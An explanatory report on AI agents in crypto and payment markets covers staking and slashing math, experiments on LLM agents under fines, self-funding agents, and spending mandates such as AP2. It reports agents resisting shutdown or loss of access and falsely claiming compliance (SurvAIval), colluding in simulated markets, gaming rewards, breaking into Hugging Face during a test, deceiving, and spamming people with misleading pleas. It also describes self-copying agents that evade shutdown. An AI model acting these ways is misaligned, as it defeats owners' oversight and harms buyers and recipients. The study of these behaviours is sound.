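Yu and colleagues traced 925,323 holders of tokens linked to 11 agent treasuries on Solana. The treasuries had more than $30 million in paper gains, while the holders had lost a combined $191.7 million. The richest 1% of wallets took 81.4% of all gains, and the median return was negative on every platform. These figures don't cover tokens on Virtuals, but they show that an agent's treasury can gain value on paper while most buyers of its token lose money.

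The tokens' prices also had little to do with the agents' business. Some tokens had a market value more than 10,000 times the money their agents managed, while the ratio for established blockchain finance services was below 1.

### When the stake loses its value

Suppose the data-cleaning firm has to post its stake in a project's token. It deposits tokens worth 800 dollars, and the price then falls by 60%, leaving the stake worth 320 dollars. If the firm has a 25% chance of losing the stake after selling the customer list, its expected loss is 80 dollars, which is less than the 200 dollars it gains.

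Such a fall is not far-fetched. TAO cost about 345 dollars in March 2026 and 153 in early December, a drop of 56%. To have 800 dollars left after a 60% fall, the firm would need to start with

800 / (1 − 0.6) = 2,000 dollars.

The contract could instead require the firm to add tokens whenever the price drops. That works for a slow decline, but a firm that has already stolen the list has little reason to add more.

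A scandal that calls for slashing can itself cause the fall. If news of the theft cuts the price by 60%, the shop can recover at most 320 dollars. It may get less if few people trade the token. In a basic trading pool with 2,500 dollars on the other side, selling tokens quoted at 320 dollars brings in only

320 / (1 + 320/2,500) ≈ 284 dollars.

The firm still loses 800 dollars compared with before the scandal, 480 from the price fall and 320 from slashing. A price fall caused by the scandal therefore reduces the shop's compensation more than it weakens deterrence, as long as the firm can't protect itself from the fall. Other holders also lose 60% of the value of their tokens, although they did nothing wrong.

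The firm can protect itself by betting against the token. Before selling the list, it borrows tokens worth 800 dollars and sells them. After the scandal, it buys the same number back for 320 dollars and returns them, keeping 480 dollars. This profit reduces the cost of being caught from 800 dollars to 320.

More generally, let the firm bet against tokens worth N, and let d be the fraction by which the price falls if the theft comes to light. With g as the gain from theft, S as the original value of the stake and q as the chance of exposure and slashing, cheating changes the firm's expected profit by

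g + q(dN − S).

To deter theft, the stake must satisfy

S > g/q + dN.

A bet of 800 dollars raises the minimum stake from 800 to 1,280 dollars. The firm chooses N after it knows S, so it can make a bet large enough that no fixed stake deters theft. With an 800-dollar stake and certain exposure, the firm breaks even when N is 1,000 dollars (200 + 0.6 × 1,000 − 800 = 0) and profits from theft when N is larger. It might then publicise the theft itself.

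This calculation leaves out the cost of borrowing tokens. A small firm is also unlikely to move the price of a large token by 60%, and few people may be willing to lend a small token. The danger is greatest where the token is easy to trade and depends heavily on one operator. Staking USDC avoids the problem, and the project can still pay rewards in its own token.

### Can tokens start a market?

Defenders reply that tokens solve a problem stablecoins can't. Customers and providers each won't join a new market without the other. A project can pay its first providers in tokens, which gain value if the project succeeds, so those providers have a reason to help it.

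Bittensor offers some support for this. Particle.news reports that Covenant trained a language model, Covenant-72B, across more than 70 computers or groups of computers and released it for others to use. Its score of 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, is modest for 2026, but the project shows that tokens can bring contributors together for a demanding technical task. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a similar system, in which validators test randomly selected contributions and reward the useful ones. Training suits this approach because a validator can measure whether a contribution improves the model, whereas it is much harder to measure whether a firm kept a customer list confidential.

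The evidence that tokens align contributors with a project over the long term is weaker. Covenant left soon after its model helped raise TAO's price by roughly 90%. Contributors share a project's interests only while they hold its token, which may not be long if the token is easy to sell. A compulsory holding period would keep their interests aligned for longer, but it would also force small firms to bear the price risk. Rewards also lose value when the price falls. Daily rewards of 3,600 TAO were worth about $1.2 million in March and less than half that by December.

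In *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 275 AI-related tokens from April 2025 to September 2026. About 71% still traded at the end, but the group's total value had fallen by 36.4%, and almost none of the loss came from tokens that had disappeared. Many early supporters who kept their tokens were therefore not rewarded for it. This doesn't mean the projects failed, because token prices are a poor measure of useful work.

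Issuing new tokens also has a cost, because it dilutes existing holdings. Such a subsidy makes sense if paying customers eventually replace it. Bittensor plans service credits with a fixed dollar value, which users would create by destroying alpha. Sales of those credits would be better evidence of demand than the price of TAO, and customers would no longer have to guess what a job will cost next month.

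### Agents that promote their owners' tokens

Suppose the data-cleaning firm's owner holds 50,000 dollars' worth of a project's token. A 1% rise in the price is worth 500 dollars, or 50 times the fee for cleaning the list. The owner could instruct the firm's agent to praise the project or to recommend services that accept only its token. Customers who follow that advice push the price up, and the owner can sell tokens to them.

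Agents that give investment advice face this conflict directly. Yu and colleagues list two such agents, AIXBT and Truth Terminal, that are tied to tokens of their own. The advice may be sincere, but followers can't judge it properly without knowing what the people behind the agent hold. The ledger shows which wallets hold the tokens but usually doesn't identify their owners, so a useful disclosure would name the principal and list its holdings and recent sales. Maymin, for example, discloses co-owning a project on Bittensor, which lets readers allow for that interest.

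Evaluators can have the same conflict when they decide whether to slash a stake. If an evaluator holds 1,000 dollars' worth of the project's token and a guilty verdict would cut the price by 60%, an honest guilty verdict costs it 600 dollars. Posting its bond in the same token gives it even more reason to avoid that verdict. The shop should therefore ask for evaluators that hold little of the token and post their bonds in USDC.

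## Whether gains and losses change what an AI agent does

Stakes, reputations and tokens only work if somebody would rather gain money than lose it. We can safely assume this of the data-cleaning firm's owner, but the firm's agent runs on a language model, which has no expenses of its own. Suppose the owner has staked 800 dollars and a thief offers the agent 200 dollars for the shop's customer list. The stake can influence the agent in three ways: its instructions may describe the possible loss, a developer may have trained the model on such losses, or the owner may restrict or replace an agent that loses money.

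### How a loss can reach an agent

Changing the agent's instructions works fastest. The owner can add a sentence about the 800 dollars, and it applies from the agent's next decision. The agent can also keep notes on past fines and read them before later jobs. How much these methods change its behavior depends on the model and the wording. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents need resources to survive. GPT-4o attacked others in 83.3% of cases, but in only 16.7% after the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. The researchers interpret the attacks as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, but such a large drop from one sentence could equally mean that how a loss is described matters more than the loss itself.

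During training, the developer lets the model attempt many jobs, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. If the score is net earnings and the stake is below the 800-dollar minimum calculated earlier, theft pays on average, so training would make it more likely. The model also learns slowly from rare penalties. If it steals in one job out of 1,000 and loses the stake for a quarter of those thefts, it receives an average of one penalty per 4,000 jobs. Small firms mostly rent models that they can't retrain, and the developer may never hear about a lost stake.

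The owner's reaction works even if the agent does not respond to money. After losing the stake, the owner can cut the agent's permissions or switch to another model within minutes, but the ruling may come weeks after the theft, when the agent has already handled many more lists. Owners will also tend to keep agents whose thefts nobody discovers. The owner's reaction still seems the most reliable of the three routes, provided the owner bears the loss and controls the agent.

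The experiments on games and markets described here tested only how instructions and notes about gains and losses affect what models do, without retraining the models.

### Games with a common pot

Early tests left out penalties. In GovSim (2024), five agents shared a resource that they could exhaust. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that even the best models preserved it in fewer than 54% of cases. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which five agents used a shared resource with 100% efficiency with agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only talk to each other.

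In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents decide whether to punish or reward one another. Seven agents played 15 rounds and each received 20 tokens per round. They chose how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Before contributing, each agent joined either a group without sanctions or one whose members could spend a token to take three tokens from another member or give another member one token.

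If all seven join the same group, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes. Contributing nothing instead of 20 tokens therefore gains it

20 × (1 − 0.23) ≈ 15.4 tokens.

The other six can wipe out this gain by spending one token each on punishment, which costs the free rider 18.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
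|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Not given | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did but almost never punished anyone, so fear of punishment probably doesn't explain its cooperation. o1-mini contributed the least of the models and usually chose the group where nobody could punish it. Optional stakes could have the same weakness, since the operators who most need a penalty can choose a market without one.

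These models date from 2024, and the results may not carry over to current ones. Models also differ in whether they follow the payoffs. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a similar ten-round game. People usually contribute less as such a game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. They didn't fall in the last round either, even when the instructions identified it and free riding could no longer have consequences. Teo concludes that the models recognise a type of game and apply a fixed level of reasoning to it. But Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models stopped cooperating in the last round. An operator would have to test its own model to know which pattern to expect.

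### Fines for dividing a market

The clearest evidence that penalties can change agents' conduct comes from research on price collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. They were replicating a 2024 experiment in which models learned to divide such a market between themselves without communicating.

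That earlier experiment's numbers show why this is tempting. A product's price is 100 dollars minus half the total quantity on sale. One firm makes product A for 40 dollars and product B for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. If they compete, each firm's best choice is to make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for 63.33 dollars, and each firm earns 1,444 dollars per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at 70 dollars and earn

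60 × (70 − 40) = 1,800 dollars.

Dividing the market therefore brings each firm an extra 356 dollars per round, at the buyers' expense.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a market without rules, one where the instructions banned collusion, and one with fines. In the market with fines, a conventional program looked for signs of collusion, such as a single firm dominating a product. It issued warnings first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars, and finally suspensions. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced later penalties. With the profits above, the lowest fine would cost a colluding firm 630 dollars, enough to outweigh the extra 356 dollars from colluding if the firm is fined at least 56% of the time.

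| | No rules | Written ban | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Each column covers 90 runs across six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fines reduced collusion in all six. The written ban had little overall effect, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with the ban than without it.

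Fines may not explain all of the improvement. In the market with fines, the models also received a notice every round with their current status, the possible penalty and advice on how to recover. The main comparison can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of these notices. A market with the same notices but no deductions would help separate the two.

The researchers also measured collusion with the same kind of market-share figures that triggered the fines. Two firms could learn to share each product more evenly while still producing too little of both, which would keep prices high even though the program would classify the market as competitive. Severe collusion fell by almost 90%, but profits fell by only 16%, and the fines themselves may account for part of that drop. The experiment shows that the models largely stopped doing what the program detected, but not how much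 buyers would have gained.

### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also encourage the conduct it is meant to stop. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres nearly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but the fine led them to see the extra time as a service they could buy.

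There seems to be no comparable experiment on language models. Models learn from human writing, so they might make the same shift, but they might also treat any mention of a fine as a sign that the conduct is wrong. In the simulated market, the program imposed 427 fines in 90 runs, almost five per run, which means that many firms didn't change their behavior after their first fine. Some may have accepted the fines as a cost of business. Others may have changed their output too slowly to avoid another fine, because the program examined several rounds at once.

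An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by varying the size of the fine and then removing it. If the models treat the fine as a price, collusion should fall as the fine rises and return once the fine is removed. If they treat it as a prohibition, even a small fine should reduce collusion, and the effect should last after the fine is removed.

If the firm's instructions say "copying a customer's file costs 800 dollars", an agent might sell the file to anyone who offers 1,000. The firm would be safer if it forbade copying outright and mentioned losing the stake as a separate consequence. Suspension is also less like a price than a fine is, because an agent can't pay to continue.

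### Earning the reward without doing the task

An agent that pursues a measured reward may find an easier way to earn it than doing the work. If the firm's agent earns 10 cents per corrected address, it can "correct" addresses that were already right. If it earns 10 dollars whenever the evaluator approves, it gains as much from persuading the evaluator as from cleaning the list.

Training can strengthen this tendency. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that training models on people's approval can make the models' wrong answers more convincing. Training an agent on successful escrow payments might have the same effect, since the agent would earn the same reward for bad work that an evaluator mistakenly approved as for good work.

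Agents can pursue a score even when no money is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Paying for a high score would give an agent's owner a reason to tolerate such behaviour.

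There is also some evidence of deception in simulated economies. Ruan and Zhang cite a simulation, La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents behaved deceptively without being told to. That figure doesn't show that money caused the deception. Establishing the cause would require a comparison with agents that had nothing to gain.

Agents that buy can also be deceived. The manipulated directory listings described earlier changed which seller a model chose, although the service was no better. Sun and colleagues define persuasion robustness as the requirement that messages containing the same facts should lead to the same decision. The shop could test its evaluator for this by submitting one cleaned list twice, once with a plain description and once with the provider's sales pitch. If the verdicts differ systematically, the provider can profit from better wording.

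Sellers and platforms may learn to exploit such weaknesses without agreeing to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which each side separately discovers tactics that work on shopping agents and reinforce the other side's tactics. Fines for collusion between competing sellers wouldn't cover this, because the sellers and platforms aren't competitors.

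### Taking resources away from an agent

The owner's power to restrict or replace an agent is useful only if the agent doesn't obstruct it. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obstruct such decisions, using 15 models and 142 scenarios. A simulated person asked an agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as shutting down, reporting its own error or handing over to a replacement. The researchers recorded what the agent said and what it did with its tools.

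The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse such decisions in 26.4% of episodes. In 70% of those episodes, or about 18% of the total, the step the person needed never happened. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scenarios deliberately included pressures to resist, so the rates in ordinary use could be much lower.

Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, in 69% of episodes. They blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when threatened with deletion, but in only 12% when threatened with restriction. An owner who wants cooperation may therefore do better to reduce an agent's permissions than to threaten to erase it.

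In 43% of the cases where the agent resisted, it said that it would comply or already had, but never did. The owner of the data-cleaning firm should therefore cancel the agent's keys directly instead of asking it to stop using them.

An agent that resists giving up resources might also collect more of them than its job requires. Money is useful for almost any goal, and Zhang and colleagues cite a mathematical result that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. But the tests concern resources an agent already has, and real cases of agents acquiring more are hard to find. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not try to buy replacement computing power or copy themselves elsewhere, but it predicts that later agents will.

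### Agents that pay for their own computing

Some developers want agents to depend on money from the start. Xu proposes agents that buy computing time and electricity with their earnings, so that no person has to handle their finances. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out four levels of independence:

1. A person or company pays the agent's costs.
2. The agent earns enough to cover them, but its host can still switch it off.
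3. The agent copies itself to new servers faster than others can shut the copies down.
4. The agent also adapts its own code and methods when conditions change.

To reach the second level, an agent needs an expected income that covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about 200 dollars in a week, or 1.19 dollars an hour, by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a system that costs about one dollar an hour to run. An agent with that income and that running cost would just break even, as long as readers kept coming and its other costs stayed below 19 cents an hour. Qu and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

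iLands is the largest example for which figures are available. People create agents on the platform, and the agents spend credits, called tokens, whenever they think or act. In September 2026, according to a post by its founder, Kaixin Tang, that Smith (2026) reproduced, the platform had more than 27,000 agents. They spent an average of 230 tokens a day, and 1,000 tokens bought about a dollar's worth of computing. An average agent therefore cost 23 cents a day, and its starting balance of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens would last between 13 and 43 days.

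An iLands agent whose balance reaches zero enters a recoverable state. Only 173 agents, about 0.6%, were in that state, but Tang wrote that the company was still covering much of the cost, so most of these agents were not yet supporting themselves. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reports 77,508 active agents by 23 October and describes a few sales, including a song licence for 100 dollars.

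Conway Research's *Automaton* is open-source software for agents that are meant to pay their running costs from what they earn. An agent switches to a cheaper model when its credit runs low and stops when it reaches zero. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with the project's founder, reports that thousands of agents were already running and could use up 1,000 dollars of server credit within minutes. This doesn't show that the agents earn enough to cover their spending.

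People keep much of the control in most of these projects. An Automaton's creator writes its first instructions, can add money, and has the right to inspect every change it makes to itself. The founder's company provides the servers it runs on. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a company run by an AI agent, but a person opened the company's accounts and supplied a prepaid card with 100 dollars. The company had no revenue by the end of its second day, and its main product was a guide to running such a business.

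The forum post *Ode to Tunnel Vision* quotes a description of Spore.fun in which no creator directly controls an agent after its launch. The agents issue and promote their own crypto tokens to survive, and unsuccessful ones must destroy themselves. Such an agent needs people to buy its token, and advertising may attract buyers more easily than useful work does.

### What pressure to earn does to conduct

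iLands shows what agents may do when they have to find customers. In September 2026, they sent unsolicited emails to journalists, academics and lawyers. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists offers to fact-check an article for 20 dollars and to describe footage from exposed surveillance cameras. The philosopher Jeff Sebo received about 40 emails in a week, most of them asking for money. The writer of Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) received more than a dozen in three days.

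Some emails appealed to pity. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an agent called Yun, which had received no orders in 26 days and called finding work "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture resembled a child. The appeal made Yun's situation sound worse than it was, because an agent whose balance reaches zero enters a recoverable state.

The emails make sense for an agent that counts only its own costs. An average day's activity costs 23 cents, so one 20-dollar sale pays for 87 days, and an agent can afford many failed attempts. The recipients lose time, but the agent's balance doesn't include that loss. Tang apologised and said a review had found that neither the platform nor any person had directed the emails. iLands then added an unsubscribe link and began reviewing limits on how many messages agents can send.

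Nobody compared these agents with similar ones that had unlimited credit, so this episode isn't a controlled test. The agents may have sent the emails because the platform encourages them to find work regardless of their balance. A better test would give the same model the same job and vary only the amount of money it has left. There seems to be no published experiment of exactly this kind.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) comes close to testing whether losses change an agent's behavior. It describes an agent that managed a company's finances and was told the company would dismiss it after consecutive losses. It also tests models on 1,000 cases in which their survival is threatened, and concludes that leading models may take harmful risks under such pressure. But in the simulation with GPT-4o, three other models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) always carried out tasks that put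 their survival at risk. Survival pressure therefore affects some models in some settings, and nobody has established how often a low balance alone leads to misconduct.

### Whether agents should fund themselves

Supporters argue that an agent that can survive only on voluntary payments has to offer something useful. Xu adds that people couldn't approve the payments of millions of agents, so agents need to manage their own money. The founder of Automaton presents openness as a safety measure, because outsiders can study these agents while they are still weak, instead of first encountering them after companies have developed them in private. Qu and colleagues describe a self-funding arrangement in which the agent keeps what it needs and passes part of any surplus to its developer. They expect developers to prefer arrangements that pay them.

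The first argument depends on people paying only for honest work, but fraud also brings in money. Automaton tries to prevent it with a written constitution that forbids spam and deception and tells the agent to accept "death" before harming anyone. COAI's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* objects that nobody has verified whether an agent close to running out of money would obey these rules. Evidence on written rules supports that concern. The ban on collusion barely changed the simulated market, and Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which written rules reduced blackmail by models but didn't eliminate it. Automaton's switch to a cheaper model could make matters worse, because the agent would be under the most pressure while running on a model that may be less able to follow complicated rules.

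A self-funding agent is also hard to deter with money, because it can't lose more than it has. A new iLands agent starts with credit worth 3 to 10 dollars. If it obtained the shop's customer list and sold it for 200 dollars, a fine of 800 dollars would take at most its small balance and whatever remained of the 200. The shop could require an 800-dollar deposit first, but few agents could earn that much from 10-dollar jobs while paying for their computing. A person who supplies the deposit has a reason to supervise the agent, as long as they can still restrict it or switch it off.

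## Limiting and proving what an agent may spend

The owner of the data-cleaning firm can limit the damage its agent does by restricting how much money the agent can reach and what it can buy. The owner can do this without knowing whether the agent responds to fines. Sellers and banks also want proof that the owner agreed to a purchase. That proof is meant to come from a mandate, which is a signed, checkable statement of what a principal allows an agent to buy and within what limits.

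### What a cap saves and what it costs

Suppose the firm's agent can pay 5 dollars for a batch of address lookups, and can do so every two seconds. A software fault makes it buy the same batch again and again, and the owner takes ten minutes to notice and stop it. By then it has made 300 payments and lost

300 × 5 = 1,500 dollars.

A daily cap of 50 dollars would block every payment after the tenth, so the firm would lose 50 dollars. A cap of 5 dollars per payment would block none of them, because no payment exceeds it.

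The daily cap gives less protection against a fault that nobody notices. The agent could lose 50 dollars a day for 30 days, which again comes to 1,500 dollars. An expiry date or a cap on the total would limit this. The reset time also matters. If the cap resets at midnight, a fault that starts a minute earlier can use up two days' allowance, or 100 dollars, almost at once.

Simultaneous payments can also exceed a spending cap, as they did with the shared x402 allowances described earlier, unless the wallet reserves the money for each payment before signing it.

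Caps also interrupt legitimate work. A job with 500 doubtful addresses needs 5 dollars of lookups at one cent each, so the 50-dollar cap covers ten such jobs a day. If twelve arrive, two have to wait. If those two customers go elsewhere, the firm loses 20 dollars in fees and saves 10 dollars on lookups, a net loss of 10 dollars. If this happens one day in 20, the cap costs the firm an average of 50 cents a day.

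Raising the cap to 100 dollars would avoid that cost but could add 50 dollars to the loss from each fault. If p is the daily probability of a fault that uses up the whole cap, the higher cap is worthwhile when

50 × p < 0.50, so p < 1%.

An owner who can quickly approve a temporary increase may do better with the lower cap.

These caps limit only the money the agent spends, so none of them would stop it from sending the shop's customer list to a thief.

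### Where wallets enforce the rules

The owner's 50-dollar limit is safer in code that the model can't change than in the agent's instructions. The model might misread an instruction, or someone might talk it out of following one.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe several places on the blockchain where such code can go. With a token allowance, the owner uses the USDC contract to let the agent's account take up to 50 dollars from the firm's account, and the contract subtracts each payment from that amount. This limits the total, but not how fast the agent spends it or who receives it. A contract can also restrict which functions an agent may use, such as letting it buy lookups but not withdraw money. A smart-contract wallet is more flexible because it holds the firm's money and checks every payment against the owner's rules, which can depend on the time and on how much the agent has already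 spent.

| Rule | What it blocks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | One very large payment | Many small payments |
| Cap per day | Rapid losses | A full day's loss, repeated daily |
| Approved recipients | Payments to strangers | Useless purchases from an approved seller |
| Expiry | Use of a forgotten permission | Any loss before the expiry date |
| Second approval | Payments that the second person would refuse | A careless approval, or several payments just below the threshold |
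| Revocation | Payments after the owner reacts | Payments that have already settled |

Ordinary wallet software can enforce the same rules if its provider holds the key and refuses to sign payments that break them. The provider can change a rule without the network fee and delay that, as Mao and colleagues note, come with changing one in a smart contract. (Their review attributes spending limits to ERC-8004, but that standard defines only the registries described earlier.) But software rules fail if the agent gets the key, because it can then sign payments with a different program. Rules in a smart-contract wallet apply whichever program signs, as long as the agent's key can't change them.

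Another AI agent could give the second approval instead of a person, but Mao and colleagues warn that agents using the same model may share its weaknesses. The committees of evaluators discussed earlier may have the same problem.

Revocation is useful only if it is fast, because without a cap the faulty agent in the example costs the firm 150 dollars a minute. Revoking the agent's access to the key may not be enough, since payments it has already signed can remain valid until they expire. The owner may have to cancel them separately or move the money to another account.

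### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Wallet rules protect the owner, but a seller usually can't see them. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give sellers and payment companies evidence of what a buyer authorised. Version 0.2, from April 2026, has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay and by what method. According to UCP, a companion protocol that handles the order, the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

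Suppose the shop owner uses AP2 to pay for the 10-dollar cleaning job by card. With the owner present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would take the purchase through these steps:

1. The shop's agent arranges the job, and the data-cleaning firm signs an offer that states the work and the price.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the purchase to the shop owner. This is a screen that runs on conventional code, with no language model involved.
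3. The owner approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the owner's key.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet company. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the firm. The firm checks that the mandate matches its offer and starts the payment.
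6. The firm's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this offer. The processor and the firm each sign a receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the firm's offer, so a thief who steals the Payment Mandate can't use it for a different order. One company may play several of these roles. The agent's supplier can sign in place of the owner, but that signature shows only that the supplier vouches for the owner's consent.

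### Buying while the owner is away

If the shop owner wants the agent to buy later without asking, the trusted surface signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a specific purchase. They also include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key and presents them with the open ones.

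| | Owner present | Owner absent |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the offer | The firm | The firm |
| Who signs the limits | Nobody, as there are none | The owner |
| Who signs the specific purchase and payment | The owner | The agent |
| What the firm checks | The mandate matches its offer | The same, and that the order is within the limits |
| What the credential provider checks | The owner authorised this payment | The agent's payment is within the owner's limits |

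According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits can cover price, total budget, the number and frequency of payments, sellers, products, payment methods and dates. In one example, an agent may buy a particular pair of shoes from one shop for at most $200, and the permission expires after an hour. If a seller or payment company can't evaluate one of the limits, it must reject the purchase, but it may ask the owner to approve it directly.

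The documentation defines the price range in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A developer who misreads the unit could allow payments 100 times too large.

A more serious problem is that the agent might use one open mandate several times. Suppose the owner authorises a single 10-dollar job with any of five firms. A manipulated agent could sign five purchases and spend 50 dollars. To prevent this, AP2 requires the agent's software to wait until a seller or payment company has rejected one purchase before signing another. Payment companies may also refuse overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. This looks like the weakest part of the design, because protection against a manipulated agent depends largely on code run by the agent's supplier. The documentation suggests keeping the signing key under the control of conventional code,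 so that the language model can't use it freely.

AP2 protects against forgotten mandates mainly by making them expire. Its documentation recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task. It also recommends giving the owner a list for managing active mandates and notifications about what the agent is doing. It does not specify how an owner would withdraw a mandate through a trusted surface that another company runs. In an emergency, blocking the card may be the safest option.

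### Agent credentials from the card networks

Card networks can enforce limits when a bank authorises a payment. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token to use instead of the card number, within limits set by the cardholder. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues considered this unsuitable for frequent small payments because the network has to authorise each one separately. Mastercard has since turned to x402 for such payments.

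Roberts describes a Mastercard demonstration in which the maker of a granola bar gives an agent 400 dollars to run an advertising campaign. The money covers the social media platforms' charges, images, music and a script. The budget limits the owner's loss to 400 dollars, but the agent still decides whether to spend 20 or 300 dollars on music.

A credential can also identify an agent without showing what its owner has approved. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unofficial guide to AP2, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol of October 2025 lets a seller's server check that an agent is authentic. A seller could recognise the shop's agent without knowing whether the owner had approved a 10-dollar job or a 1,000-dollar one.

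The card industry is trying to fill this gap. EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents' card payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the companies involved in a payment access to information about what the consumer authorised. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today.

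A shop may have to support several of these systems. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies are trying to make their systems work together. A limit may not be fully enforced when a purchase passes between systems, for example if one has a daily budget and the next has only a cap per payment. A system that doesn't recognise a limit should therefore reject the purchase, as AP2 requires.

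### Passing spending power down a chain

Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that when agents hire other agents, every step with economic consequences has to stay within the principal's mandate, and that checking whether the account holder gave permission is no longer enough.

Limits should therefore get narrower each time one agent lets another spend money. If the shop owner lets an agent spend 50 dollars a day, that agent might let a second agent spend 10 dollars on data services by Friday. The second agent could then let a third spend 2 dollars on address lookups today. No agent should be able to pass on more money, more time or a wider choice of sellers than it has.

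Mao and colleagues recommend permissions of this kind and cite an older technique called macaroons. A macaroon is a digital permission with a code that proves it is genuine. Anyone who holds it can add a restriction and calculate a new code:

new code = H(old code, new restriction).

The function H is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The second agent passes on only the new code, so the third can't recover the old one and remove the restriction. Whoever issued the original permission knows the secret used to make the first code, so they can check the whole series by recalculating it.

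When an agent lets other agents spend from its budget, limiting each one separately doesn't limit the total. If an agent with a 50-dollar limit allows ten others to spend 10 dollars each, every permission is below the limit, but together they can spend 100. The shares have to add up to at most 50, or all ten agents have to draw on one account that enforces the cap. Cancelling the first agent's permission should also cancel every permission derived from it.

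Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues mention a system called Kite that ties each payment to a user, a particular agent and a session, which makes it easier to trace the payment to the person who delegated it.

Hiring a firm is different from sharing a budget because once the shop has paid the data-cleaning firm 10 dollars, the firm's agent buys lookups with the firm's own money, under limits the firm's owner chose. The shop owner's mandate no longer covers that spending, but the customer list still belongs to the shop. If the agent sends the list to an address-checking service, the service may receive a valid payment from the firm and have no way to know that the shop would have objected.

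The evidence is also split among several companies because AP2, to protect privacy, shows each one only the limits it needs to check. The seller receives the Checkout Mandate, while the credential provider and payment processor receive the Payment Mandate. An investigator can match the two mandates by their hash, but AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep them or how an investigator can obtain them. Even a complete set of mandates for the shop's purchase wouldn't show which lookups the firm bought for that job, unless the firm recorded the connection.

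### Valid payments for the wrong thing

A valid signature doesn't show that a purchase was what the principal wanted. If the shop's mandate allows any data-cleaning job for up to 10 dollars, the agent can hire the worst firm on the market and every check will pass. According to Sun and colleagues, AP2, like x402, authorises payment but doesn't evaluate the work.

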